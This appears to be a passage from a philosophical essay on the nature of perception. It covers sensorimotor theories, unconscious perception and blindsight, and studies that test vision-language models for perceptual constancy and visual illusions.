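The robot needn't contain the cosine formula to do this. According to O'Regan and Noë, it needn't even have learned the rule. Their example is a guided missile. When the missile turns left, the target moves right in its sights. They say that the guidance system has mastery of such changes when it uses them to follow the target. The system loses that mastery if it doesn't use the camera's signal properly, even if the camera still works. They add that mastery depends on what the system is for, so their condition relies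 on function too. A fairground ride built from the same parts, they say, would need to lurch about in ways that a missile must not.

### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on kittens they had raised in the dark. For three hours a day over eight weeks, they put the kittens in pairs on a lighted carousel. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other through equivalent movements, so the two received much the same visual stimulation. The carried kitten could move its legs but couldn't use them to move around.

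Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, but the carried ones showed no sign of doing so.

Being carried might have just made those kittens unwilling to respond to what they saw. Hein and colleagues tested this in 1970 by having each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. The kitten passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so a general reluctance to move can't explain the result.

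Other researchers had trouble repeating the original finding. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that carried kittens pay less attention. In their experiment, kittens that couldn't walk about but could watch toy cars racing on a track learned to distinguish the two sides of the cliff. Kittens that got similar light but had nothing interesting to look at did not. This is good evidence that a kitten needn't walk to learn about depth, but it doesn't show that movement is unnecessary, because the kittens often moved their heads while they watched the cars.

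Research on people went through a similar change. Held found that people wearing prisms, which shift the whole view to one side, adapted if they walked around but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Several later studies found that people who hadn't moved themselves also adapted, and by the late 1970s most researchers thought self-produced movement helps but isn't essential.

The kitten results therefore support only a weakened form of the claim about development. Roboticists have since made the same comparison with a small robot, and found that its visual detectors and behaviour developed differently when it moved itself than when something else moved it. We can explain this difference without supposing that the robot sees, because a system that moves itself learns different things from its input.

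### Pictures on the skin

The second body of evidence comes from devices that turn pictures into touch. *Seeing with the skin* (1970), by White, Saunders and colleagues, describes a television camera that controlled 400 small vibrators in the back of a dental chair. Each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was bright, so a person in the chair felt the picture as a pattern on their back. The researchers tested 30 blind people, 25 of them blind from birth, and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people.

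In one task, people had to say whether a shape was a circle, a square or a triangle. With a fixed camera and no correction, they were still close to guessing after 60 trials. When the researchers corrected them, people reached 60 per cent correct after 54 trials and took about six seconds to answer. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got every answer right in their third set of 18 trials, in a second or less.

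People's descriptions of their experience also changed, from feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed to objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Psychologists call the latter distal attribution. Some users ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image. O'Regan and Noë treat these results as direct confirmation of their theory.

These results don't show that people locate objects in space only when they control the camera. White and colleagues compared a fixed camera with one that the user moved, so the difference might come from the camera's movement, regardless of who moved it. They also corrected their early belief that people could make out almost no shapes with a fixed camera. Experienced blind users could tell vertical lines from horizontal ones almost perfectly while hardly moving the camera, though they did need to scan to judge which edge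 of a tilted checkerboard was farther away. But some sighted people described two rods rotating on a turntable as moving in depth the first time they felt them, although in this case the rods themselves were moving.

Later work has confirmed the basic effect with much simpler equipment. Loomis, Klatzky and Giudice (2016) report that a single vibrator is enough for distal attribution when users can move the camera and observe how the vibration changes. In an experiment by Charles Lenay that O'Regan and Noë describe, people wore one light sensor on a finger and felt a vibration or heard a beep whenever it pointed at a lamp. They soon said that they sensed something in front of them, even when there was no signal. However, *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* notes that only some trained users of such devices report this effect.

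Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, accepts that controlling the camera matters but explains it differently. The brain has to work out the most likely cause of the vibrations, which is normally something touching the skin. Moving a camera doesn't normally change what the user feels on her back, so when it does, touch becomes an unlikely explanation. Control also tells her where the camera is pointing. Without knowing this, she might know that something was on the left of the picture but not where it was in relation to her own body.

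On this account, movement is a source of evidence that another source could replace. Briscoe says a passive user could in principle get reliable information about the camera's position in some other way. One could test this by having someone else move the camera while a second signal indicated to the user where it pointed. If users then located objects in front of them, the result would count against even the claim that they need practical knowledge of how their own movements change the input. O'Regan and Noë could answer that the users had learned the device's rules before the test, so the experimenters would need to test beginners.

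It is also unclear whether people who use these devices see. O'Regan and Noë think they do, in the way that someone with one eye or no colour vision sees. Briscoe cites an experiment in which four blind people trained for a week with a device that stimulates the tongue. When researchers then applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that normally serves vision, the four felt tingling on their tongues. He takes this and other brain research to suggest that the experience remains like touch in some respects, even though it gives people information about distant things, as sight does.

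### People who cannot move, and people at the cinema

A person whose arms and legs are paralysed can see the tree outside her window. This doesn't count against the claim about development, since she probably moved around as a child. It counts only slightly against the other claims, because she can probably still move her eyes and may know how the tree would look from the garden, even though she can't go there.

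A camera flash is harder to explain on this view, because it can show us a whole room but ends long before anyone can move an eye in response. O'Regan and Noë can answer with an example they take from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay. If you hold a bottle still, you soon have very little sensation in your hand, but you keep feeling a bottle because your brain is ready for what would happen if your hand slid up to the neck. Similarly, someone who sees a room by a flash may be ready for what the next glance would have shown.

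This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up some of what made the theory distinctive. If being ready counts as exercising a skill, a perceiver can see without exploring at the time, but she needs an internal state that specifies what would happen if she moved. That state looks rather like a representation of the room, and O'Regan and Noë deny that seeing consists in having such representations.

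Someone watching a film of a street has no control over the camera that shot it, so turning her head won't show her any more of the street. But moving her eyes still brings different parts of the screen into focus, and blinking still hides it, so the rules that belong to the eye hold. Only the rules that belong to a solid street fail, which may be why she doesn't try to walk into it. The theory explains well how she can see the picture normally without being in a position to see the street as people who were there did.

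### A loop is easy to build

A system is part of a closed loop if its actions change its own later input. A small robot with two light sensors is enough, if the left sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left wheel. When a lamp is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the robot swings towards the lamp, which changes the light on both sensors. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient also closes a loop, and so does a thermostat, which turns on the heating that later warms its own metal strip.

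A defender could require that the system be able to relearn the rules when they change. If someone swapped the two wires, the light-following robot would turn away from lamps forever, whereas people wearing prisms miss what they reach for at first and then adjust. This requirement separates the robot from a person, but it also seems to exclude frogs. In the 1940s Roger Sperry turned frogs' eyes upside down, and the frogs kept striking in the wrong direction and never adjusted. The requirement would then imply that a normal frog doesn't see flies, which seems wrong.

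O'Regan and Noë add a different condition. In their example, a driver deep in conversation steers and brakes in response to the traffic but doesn't notice that the car ahead is red, and in that respect they compare him to an automatic pilot. He becomes visually aware of the colour when he also uses his mastery of the rules in thinking, planning or speaking. They say the same would be true of a machine.

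That excludes the light-following robot, which plans nothing, but it makes the loop less important, because planning is now the main difference between the robot and the driver who notices the red car. The condition also leaves it unclear whether the driver *perceived* the car's colour before he noticed it. O'Regan and Noë reserve the word "see" for cases of awareness, so they would say he hadn't seen it. Someone who thinks perception can be unconscious could say he had, but would then need another reason to exclude the missile.

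The loop condition also gives odd results for software. A vision-language model that labels a photograph "tree" does not affect its next input. If we gave the same model a tool to enlarge parts of the photograph, its output would affect what it received next. The tool might well help it recognise the tree, and we could measure how sensibly the model used it. But it is hard to believe that the model perceived nothing until it first zoomed in.

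### "Experience" in artificial systems

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) apply these ideas to AI. They use "enactive" for approaches that treat perceiving as skilled engagement with the world, and they think AI research has neglected four features: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy (which they connect with self-maintenance) and embodiment. In most AI systems, they say, perception comes first and action follows. Their example is a video model that has learned that traffic lights go from green to yellow to red. It can continue the sequence, but it has learned nothing it could use if the light breaks and someone has to stop the traffic.

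Rafiee and Sutton think reinforcement learning comes closer. A reinforcement learning system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward, so it gathers its own data and can find out what its actions lead to. But the fit is only partial, because designers still choose the reward and usually treat perception as a stage before action. Rafiee and Sutton also admit that they haven't yet made their ideas measurable. They leave open, among other questions, what would count as a higher degree of inseparability between action and perception, and whether a software agent with tools is embodied.

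In reinforcement learning, "experience" means the record of what a system did and what happened next, and a robot vacuum cleaner can have plenty of that. Rafiee and Sutton mostly use the word for continual interaction with an environment, but they also say that enactive views are grounded in agents' "lived experience", which suggests consciousness. A robot could pass every test with the plate and so have experience in the reinforcement learning sense. It would be a further step to say that there was something it was like for the robot to see the plate.

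O'Regan and Noë take that step deliberately, arguing that once we have explained the skills involved in seeing red and how a person uses them, there is no additional inner feeling of redness to explain. If they are right, a machine that had the same skills and used them in the same way would be visually conscious. Many philosophers reject this, but they could still accept a sensorimotor account of what perceiving is.

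Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, consider only consciousness. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description that is critical in each, from a system's behaviour up to the relation between an organism and its environment. They then combine a person's confidence in each level with evidence about a particular system. The method gives the expected results for a human being and a thermostat. For current language models, the results range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions used, and Chandaria and colleagues warn that these figures aren't empirical estimates of how likely such models are to be conscious.

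Evidence that a robot uses the effects of its own movements could therefore carry different weight on whether it perceives and whether it is conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living brain tissue could give this evidence almost no weight as a sign of consciousness and still take it as a good reason to say that the robot had found out the shape of the plate.

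## Whether perception must belong to a whole, conscious individual

A robot that finds out the shape of a plate by driving around it has many parts that respond to light. Does the robot perceive the plate, or does only some part of it do so? The same question arises for people, because much happens in a person's eyes and brain that she neither does nor knows about. Burge requires that perception be "by the individual". Other philosophers add that the individual must be conscious of what she perceives. These are separate conditions, but the dispute over unconscious perception involves both.

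### The pupil and the person

When someone walks into bright sunlight, her pupils narrow. This protects her eyes, but she doesn't narrow her pupils the way she puts on sunglasses, and she usually doesn't know it has happened. Something in her has responded to the light. She probably also sees that the day is bright, but seeing this is different from her pupils narrowing.

Burge's requirement of constancy may already exclude the pupil, if the pupil responds only to the amount of light reaching the eye. But he still needs a further condition. Suppose the circuit controlling the pupil did have constancy, and produced the same signal for the same strength of sunlight whether a person was looking at white sand or dark rock. If only the iris muscles could use that signal, the person would know no more about the sunlight than she would without it.

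Taylor (2019), in *Fuzziness in the mind*, explains why Burge thinks perception must belong to a whole individual. Psychologists use perception to explain what whole animals do, such as eating, mating and finding their way around. It can explain these things only if it belongs to the animal that does them.

Definitions that don't require perception to belong to a whole, conscious individual tend to cover too much. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher uses "perception" for the extraction of perceptual information from a stimulus, whether or not anyone experiences that information. In his contribution to Peters, Kentridge and colleagues' *Does unconscious perception really exist?*, the philosopher Ian Phillips repeats Dretske's worry that such a definition would count some allergic reactions as perceptions. For example, a person whose skin came out in a rash only after she ate peanuts would count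 as perceiving peanuts with her skin.

The usual sign that a state belongs to the individual is that it is available to what Burge calls central, coordinating agency, the capacity behind the whole animal's actions. Burge treats this availability as typical of perception but not strictly required. Phillips agrees that it isn't required, but he thinks that without it we have no positive reason to credit the state to the individual. The philosopher Ned Block has proposed three signs: the state guides the person's actions, engages her preferences or needs, or engages her understanding.

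Patient DF shows how hard the first sign can be to apply. Brain damage left her able to see colours and textures but not shapes or orientations. When researchers showed her a slot, she did little better than chance at saying which way it was tilted, or at turning a card to match it. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she was almost as accurate as other people. Critics suggested that she was just steering the card away from the edges. Block replies that video recordings show her starting to turn the card well before her hand reaches the slot.

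Block concludes that the information about the slot's tilt belongs to DF, because it guides her action. Phillips compares the control of her hand to an automatic pilot, which makes fine adjustments on a course someone else has chosen. DF chooses to post the card, but her choice doesn't set the angle of her wrist. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who studied her for years, also deny that the information guiding such movements is perceptual. The case seems to fall in between, because posting a card is plainly something DF does, unlike narrowing her pupils, but she can use the information for very little else.

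### Blindsight

A person with blindsight reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field but guesses well about things there. They have damage to the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain that is the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes.

One of the most studied patients, GY, had damage to this area on the left side. In an experiment that Taylor describes, Robert Kentridge and colleagues gave GY a cue before each target in his blind field. The cue was either in the blind field, where the target would appear, or an arrow in his healthy field pointing to that place. GY responded faster when the cue was correct than when it was misleading, so he could direct attention to something he said he couldn't see. He denied having even a feeling that something was there, and he accused the experimenters of running trials with no cues. Another patient, TN,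 walked down a corridor full of obstacles.

Burge thinks blindsight is perception, probably unconscious, and says that it involves constancies for motion, location and size. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (Phillips and Block 2016), Phillips replies that the evidence suggests otherwise. Lawrence Weiskrantz, a leading researcher on blindsight, wrote as late as 2002 that he knew of no study that had tested for constancies. Later studies found that one patient, DB, matched coloured things purely by the wavelength of the light, and that another, GY, detected motion only as a change in brightness across space and time. GY and a third patient, MS, seemed to locate objects only by sharp edges and sudden changes in the light. By Burge's own standard, these responses look like registration rather than perception.

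That is a good but not decisive reason to doubt Burge's example. A perceiver doesn't need constancy for every property, so DB's failure with colour is weak evidence about whether he has constancy for position. TN's walk suggests that he may have something like position constancy, although avoiding obstacles doesn't by itself establish it.

### Saying "no" and seeing nothing

Phillips also doubts that these patients are unconscious of what they respond to. They may have faint, degraded experiences and be reluctant to call them seeing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate people's ability to detect something from their willingness to say it is there, shows how this could happen.

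Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faint light flashes on half the trials. Ann says "yes" on 69 per cent of the trials with a flash and 31 per cent of those without. Bob says "yes" on only 2.3 per cent of the trials with a flash and 0.13 per cent of those without. The theory assumes that every trial produces some sensory response, which varies at random but is larger on average when there is a flash. People say "yes" when the response exceeds a threshold, their criterion. If *H* is the proportion of flashes that get a "yes" and *F* is the proportion of blanks that do, then sensitivity (*d′*) and bias (*c*) are

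*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For Ann, z(*H*) is 0.5 and z(*F*) is −0.5, so *d′* is 1 and *c* is 0. For Bob the two values are −2 and −3, so *d′* is again 1, but *c* is 2.5. The two of them are equally sensitive. Bob just needs a much larger response before he says "yes".

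Now suppose the experimenter shows them two intervals and asks which one contained the flash. Neither needs a threshold, because each can pick the interval with the larger response. The theory predicts that both will be right about 76 per cent of the time. Bob would then look rather like someone with blindsight, because he says he saw almost none of the flashes but still guesses well.

Phillips lists reasons why a patient might be as cautious as Bob, including low mood, lack of confidence and a criterion that suited his sight before the injury. But the calculation shows only that Bob's denials and good guesses could come from a single kind of sensory response. It doesn't show that he is conscious of the flashes, or how large a response must be before he has an experience. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* reports a similar reply by Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau, who argue that the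 relevant shifts in criterion are themselves perceptual. If so, when the response to a stimulus falls below the criterion, the person may not consciously see the stimulus. GY's complaint that there were no cues fits this reply fairly well, though a very cautious person might say the same.

Megan Peters and Lau tried to avoid the problem by not asking people whether they had seen anything. Each trial had two intervals, only one of which contained a target, which was faint and made harder to see by another image. Participants had to identify the target in both intervals, then bet on which of their two answers was right. If they had identified targets better than chance but bet no better than chance, that would have been evidence of unconscious perception. Peters and Lau found no such result. As soon as people could identify the target, they could also tell which interval it had been in. Peters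 concludes only that unconscious perception is harder to produce than researchers had realised, and notes that nobody has tried every technique.

### The colour of a disc that nobody saw

*Colour constancy for an unseen surface* (Norman, Akins and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment that bears most directly on both conditions. Participants saw a small coloured disc for 12.5 or 37.5 milliseconds, then a ring whose inner edge fitted the disc's outline. A ring that appears at the right moment can make the disc invisible. Participants had to say as quickly as possible whether the ring was blue or green.

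The disc and the ring appeared against a patchwork of colours. The simulated light on the disc resembled direct sunlight, and the simulated light on the ring resembled average daylight, which is bluer. The green ring sent the same light to the eye as the disc had. The blue ring sent different light, but it was the colour that the disc's surface would have had in daylight. The disc should have helped people name the green ring if the visual system had registered only the light from the disc, or the blue ring if it had represented the disc's surface.

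Compared with trials that had no disc, the short disc gave responses to the blue ring an advantage of 25.8 milliseconds over responses to the green ring, and the long disc gave an advantage of 31.4 milliseconds. The same ten people then tried to say whether a disc was present. Their average sensitivity was −0.006 for the short disc and 0.186 for the long one, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Two of the ten could detect the long disc, and none could detect the short one.

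Further experiments, each with ten new people, tested other explanations. The effect remained when the lighting changed on only some of the trials, so participants hadn't simply learned to expect the change. It also remained when Norman and colleagues put dark borders around the ring, so that the disc and the ring no longer had the same contrast with their surroundings. This matters because critics of Burge say that constancy might be only a response to ratios already in the light. In another experiment, people who could see the disc for nearly two seconds adjusted the ring to match it. They showed substantial constancy when they matched the material (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but none when they matched the hue itself, whereas adaptation in the retina should have affected both.

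The short disc had a clear effect, though participants' sensitivity to it was almost exactly zero. This seems to be good evidence of constancy without consciousness, as Phillips largely accepts. But there were only ten participants, and a result that doesn't differ significantly from zero doesn't prove that sensitivity was zero. If constancy is enough for perception, the participants perceived a colour without being conscious of it.

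Phillips denies that the participants themselves perceived the disc. It may have activated a representation of blue in their visual systems, which then processed a blue ring more quickly. The participants would have seen the ring sooner without being able to use any information about the disc. He makes a crude comparison with the pupil. Wider pupils can also make the next thing easier to see, but we don't perceive everything that widens them.

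Kentridge, who took part in the experiment, thinks the disc did more than that. On the model he favours, it triggered the response the participant had already prepared for that colour, so it caused the participant's own action. He accepts that this was automatic. But other experiments suggest that unseen stimuli can also make people switch between tasks or hold back a response, and he argues that the main thing they lack is flexibility. They select among responses the person has already prepared, whereas something she sees can lead her to do something new. The experiments he cites didn't test for constancy, so it remains a guess that an unseen surface colour could do all this.

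### Phillips's dilemma

Phillips (2020) argues that every supposed case of unconscious perception faces one of two problems. If researchers rely on people's reports that they saw nothing, those people may only have been cautious about saying they saw something. If researchers show that people can't detect the stimulus, it becomes doubtful that the information was available to the individual. In *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, Phillips (2018) suggests that this pattern arises because whatever makes a perception belong to the individual also makes it conscious.

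Block has tried to find cases that avoid both problems. His main examples in Phillips and Block use continuous flash suppression, in which one eye receives a bright pattern that changes about ten times a second and the other a still picture. People can go for seconds or even minutes without noticing the picture. In one study, Yi Jiang and colleagues hid a picture of a naked man or woman on one side and a scrambled version on the other. A faint striped patch then appeared on one side, and participants judged its tilt, which people do better where they are attending. Heterosexual men's attention usually moved away from the naked men. For heterosexual women and gay men, pictures of either sex tended to attract attention or have no effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had noticed a difference between the two sides.

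Block argues that sexual preferences belong to the person, so a response that reflects them does too. Phillips answers that people's pupil responses to erotic pictures also depend on their preferences. Block replies that this makes the pupil a poor example of a mere reflex, and cites a review reporting that pupils are sensitive to attention, context and imagery.

Phillips seems to have the stronger argument. Someone's mouth may water more at the smell of food she likes, which reflects her preferences, but she isn't the one making it water. Block's point about the pupil shows that an automatic response can draw on a lot of information, but not that the person controls the response. Block also says he knows of no other result in which unconscious perception reveals personal preferences so strongly.

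Understanding, Block's third sign, led to a similar dispute. Liad Mudrik and colleagues found that odd scenes, such as a basketball game with a watermelon for a ball, broke through the flashing pattern sooner than normal ones. Block takes this to show that people had unconsciously recognised the oddity. Phillips says odd scenes may just be easier to notice consciously. Block admits that many such studies had inadequate controls, but points out that Mudrik's team matched the pictures for simple features such as colour.

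Still, the dilemma doesn't rule out unconscious perception. It may show that experiments which remove every trace of awareness can't also provide a clear case of perception by the individual, which would make unconscious perception hard to demonstrate. DF also doesn't fit neatly on either side. She sees the slot and is unaware only of its tilt. She can hardly guess the tilt when asked, so caution doesn't obviously explain her failure to report it.

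Block later turned to cases like hers, in which a person consciously sees something but one of its features affects her without her awareness. Very fine stripes look plain grey, but they can still produce an after-effect that depends on their orientation. Red and green lights that alternate more than ten times a second look steady yellow, although cells in the primary visual cortex follow the alternation. Block points out that we can find the limits of conscious vision fairly exactly in such cases, but nobody has found a similar limit between what belongs to the person and what belongs only to her visual system, so we have no good reason to think that the two limits coincide. Phillips can reply that cells following a flicker are no more the person's doing than the movement of her pupils, but this reply relies on a limit between the person and her visual system that, according to Block, nobody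 has found.

### A kind with blurred edges

Both sides mostly assume that a response either is perception or is not. According to a review of *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge calls the difference between perceiving and merely sensing a "cut in nature", though he accepts that anatomy and physiology show a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision.

Taylor rejects the assumption. He agrees that perception is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature and not just in our way of classifying things. But most philosophers of biology no longer think that natural kinds in the life sciences have necessary and sufficient conditions, because such kinds evolve gradually. They treat a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because the same mechanisms produce them. Taylor's cluster for perception includes using the senses, having constancies, belonging to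 the individual and being available to attention, and he allows that it may include other properties. Something with only some of these properties may be a borderline case, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

On this view, it is indeterminate whether GY perceives. He can attend to things in his blind field and act on them when asked, but he shows little sign of constancy, and part of the normal mechanism is missing. The participants in Norman's experiment are borderline for a different reason, since they had constancy but could make only limited use of it. Taylor gives similar verdicts on the other main cases, which would explain why the dispute has lasted so long.

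This seems more plausible than insisting on a hidden answer in each case. However, Taylor doesn't put consciousness in the cluster. Someone who thinks perceiving is a way of being conscious will say that GY clearly doesn't perceive the targets if he really is unaware of them. Phillips shows how such a person could still accept everything psychologists discover. A single atom of gold isn't golden, and one could hold that gold atoms make up what we ordinarily call gold only when there are enough of them to have the familiar look. Similarly, psychologists might study a kind of state that is sometimes unconscious, while only the conscious states of that kind count as perceiving in the ordinary sense. The participants in Norman's experiment would then have been in that kind of state without perceiving anything.

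### Testing with and without consciousness

If perceiving requires consciousness, we can't show that a bee or a robot perceives without also showing that it is conscious, and Block says that there is no well-confirmed scientific theory of consciousness on which to base such a test. We could still rule out perception in some systems, because a system with no constancies would fail Burge's condition whether or not it was conscious.

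If perceiving doesn't require consciousness, we could also find evidence that a robot perceives without deciding whether there is anything it is like to be the robot. We could test whether its internal states keep track of a surface as the light changes, and whether the robot as a whole can use them. A state that only adjusted the camera's exposure, much as a reflex adjusts the pupil, would not count as the robot's perception, even if it kept track of the surface. The case would be much stronger if the robot could use the state to steer round a chair, fetch it or plan a route past it later.

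If perception by the individual is always conscious, as Phillips hypothesizes, a robot that passed the test would also give us evidence that it was conscious. But he bases this hypothesis on experiments with people, who are conscious of much else and can report it, so the experiments give us little reason to expect the same connection in a machine.

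## Testing artificial vision for perception

The simplest way to test an artificial system for constancy is to hold the distal object fixed and vary the proximal stimulus, for example by showing the system the same wall in sun and in shade. Passing this test is weak evidence of constancy, because a system that gave the same answer to everything would also pass. So an experimenter should also change the object while keeping the stimulus as similar as possible. Vision-language models are convenient subjects for such tests, since anyone can give them a picture and a question.

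### A bridge by day and by night

In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models with 236 experiments on colour, size and shape. Most of the materials were photographs or videos. An earlier version by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision Language Models*, covered 33 models.

On average, the 155 models got 72.3 per cent right on shape, 58.8 per cent on colour and 58.4 per cent on size. The shape score was significantly higher than the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Models with ten times as many parameters, the internal numbers that a network learns, scored about 12 percentage points higher overall. The number of parameters accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in scores on size, about 10 per cent on colour and 11 per cent on shape.

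OpenAI's o1 had the best overall score, 91.1 per cent, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B with 87.7 per cent. The paper's text also puts GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro above 90 per cent, but its table lists them at 84.3 and 78.8. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer systems may well do better.

Sun and colleagues think models scored highest on shape because they can judge it from simple geometric regularities, whereas colour and size require them to estimate the lighting or the layout of a scene. That may be right, but the averages make shape's lead look more secure than it is. Individual models' scores are consistent with a test of 30 items on shape, 50 on colour and 156 on size, so the result for shape depends on few items. The strongest model, o1, did nearly as well on size (92.9 per cent) as on shape (96.7 per cent), and lagged only on colour (82.0 per cent). The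 study also had no human baseline, so we can't tell whether an average of 58 per cent reflects poor constancy or confusing questions.

A bigger worry is that some questions make the correct answer easy to guess. In one item, a model is given pictures of the same bridge in daylight and lit up at night, and has to say whether the "actual color of the bridge itself" has changed. The answer is no, as it is for two similar items about buildings. Somebody could guess this without seeing the pictures, because people rarely repaint bridges and the word "actual" suggests that something else has changed. GPT-4o answered correctly and explained that the lighting was different, but a model trained on the many such explanations in textbooks and on websites could have learned the expected answer to this sort of question.

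Two useful controls would be to ask the question without the pictures and to include pairs in which somebody really has repainted the bridge. Sun and colleagues recognise the general problem when they ask whether the models' constancy is "functional", a real stability under physical changes, or merely "correlational", a by-product of what the training data happened to cover.

### Finding the same metal under another lamp

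A matching task provides fewer clues to the right answer. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) uses computer-generated pictures of objects in 135 materials that differ in colour, roughness and how metallic they are. The basic task is to choose which of two candidate objects, each in its own picture, has the same material as a reference object in a third. The candidates have the same shape and lighting as each other, but differ from the reference in either shape or lighting. Knowing about constancy doesn't tell anyone which candidate to choose.

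People chose correctly 80.2 per cent of the time. The best of 12 open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 77.0 per cent, while some older models did no better than guessing, which would give 50 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B did slightly better than people when the lighting changed (79.9 against 77.3 per cent) but clearly worse when the shape changed (74.1 against 83.1 per cent).

Another task showed two objects and asked whether they had the same material, and whether one looked glossier or more metallic. For pairs whose material properties differed, people who noticed a difference in both gloss and metallic look called the material the same only 14 per cent of the time. Qwen3.8-27B did so 39.5 per cent of the time. The model could be overapplying constancy by attributing real differences to the lighting, or it could just tend to answer "same".

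The matching results are better evidence of constancy, partly because we can compare them with people's results. But a model could still succeed by using a feature of the pictures that usually goes with the material, such as small, sharp highlights. To find out whether it does this, we need pictures in which the feature points to the wrong answer.

### When the usual clue is misleading

In most photographs, things farther away along the ground appear higher in the picture. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that this rule gave the right answer to 80.9 per cent of the questions about depth in one widely used set of test photographs, and the wrong answer to only 10.7 per cent. A model could therefore do well on the set by judging height in the picture and ignoring distance.

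Researchers built an artificial tunnel to separate an object's distance from its height in the picture. Two objects stay at fixed distances from the camera but can sit anywhere on the tunnel's floor, walls or ceiling. The experimenter can move the farther object from the top of the picture to the bottom without changing which one is farther. Everyday photographs rarely contain such scenes, so the tunnel also tests models on scenes unlike those they were trained on.

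Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher, but only 0.36 when it was lower. Guessing would give 0.5, so the model did worse than chance in the second case, as we would expect if it was judging by height. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.95 and 0.88. But on the ordinary photographs, even this model got 73.3 per cent right when the rule worked and 41.7 per cent when it failed. More training didn't reliably help either. After Min and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on two million extra examples about spatial relations, the gap between its two scores on the photographs grew from 22 to 37 percentage points.

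The large model's success in the tunnel is good evidence that it doesn't rely on height alone. It may still have used another clue, because in a tunnel that runs directly away from the camera, nearer objects also tend to appear farther from the centre of the picture. Each new control rules out one shortcut, so the evidence that a model represents distance builds up gradually, as it does with toads.

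### Pictures that everyone knows

Some visual illusions probably occur because the visual system misapplies constancy, so they could help test for it. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie across a pair of converging lines like railway tracks, and the upper one looks longer. *MindSet* (2024), a set of tests for neural networks, gives the standard explanation that the visual system treats the upper line as farther away and therefore as longer. A system that only measured lengths in the picture would not make this mistake. But these figures are famous, so a model may have learned from text both that the lines are equal and that people see them as unequal.

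Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested this with 27 classic illusions. (This is a different Sun from the one who led the study of constancy.) They altered the pictures until the correct answer changed, for example by making the two equal lines in a famous illusion unequal. A model scored only if it answered correctly both when asked whether the things were the same and when asked whether they were different. GPT-5 scored 91.7 per cent on the original pictures and 4.5 per cent on the altered ones. It kept giving the famous answer even where people reliably notice the change. When the experimenters removed the surrounding elements that cause the illusion, altering the pictures lowered its score much less, from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent.

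This is strong evidence that GPT-5 recognised the figures and recalled the answer. It is harder to tell what the model could have done without recalling the answer. Telling it to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 percentage points but lowered its score on the originals by 84 points. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* takes the gain as a sign that the model can see the difference, but we would find both changes if the model had simply switched from nearly always answering "same" to nearly always answering "different".

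Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew new versions of 25 illusions and showed them to two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He sometimes asked which line or patch *is* longer or lighter, and sometimes which *looks* longer or lighter. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time when asked what is the case. It usually gave the illusory answer when asked how things look, even when the question had stated the truth. When it named a side in these cases with extended reasoning turned on, it chose the side on which people see the illusion 85 per cent of the time. Its answers generally changed sides when Watanabe reversed the elements that cause the illusion, so it wasn't just preferring "top" or "left".

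People who have measured the lines respond in much the same way. But as Watanabe says, the models may instead have learned how people describe these figures. A model that can tell which line has the outward-pointing fins can work out which line people would call longer. For some figures, recognition seems the better explanation. The Kanizsa figure makes people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. When its parts are turned to face outwards, people don't see the triangle, but the models still reported one at least 90 per cent of the time.

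The results for questions about what is actually the case are also less impressive than they look. In every illusion picture that compared two lines, shapes or greys, the correct answer was "the same", which is also the well-known answer to such illusions. All the models except Haiku without extended reasoning detected real differences of 10 per cent almost perfectly, but the pictures with those differences lacked the misleading elements. GPT-5 failed when a picture had both a real difference and the misleading elements, and the newer models were not given that test.

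Networks that have never learned from text can show illusions too. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks trained to remove noise or blur from pictures, and found that their output shifted in the direction of human perception for several brightness illusions. But these networks don't obviously represent surfaces and lighting, so an illusion is not good evidence of constancy even when we can rule out recall.

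### The file, the picture or the scene

One illusion that Sonnet reported consistently was the checker shadow, a drawing of a chequerboard with a shadow across it. A pale square in the shadow and a dark square in the light are the same grey on the page, but the shaded one looks lighter. Watanabe counts "the same" as the physical truth, and it is true of the picture. But in the scene it shows, one square is pale and the other dark, so the "illusory" answer is correct. Asking which square is lighter is ambiguous unless the question specifies the picture or the scene.

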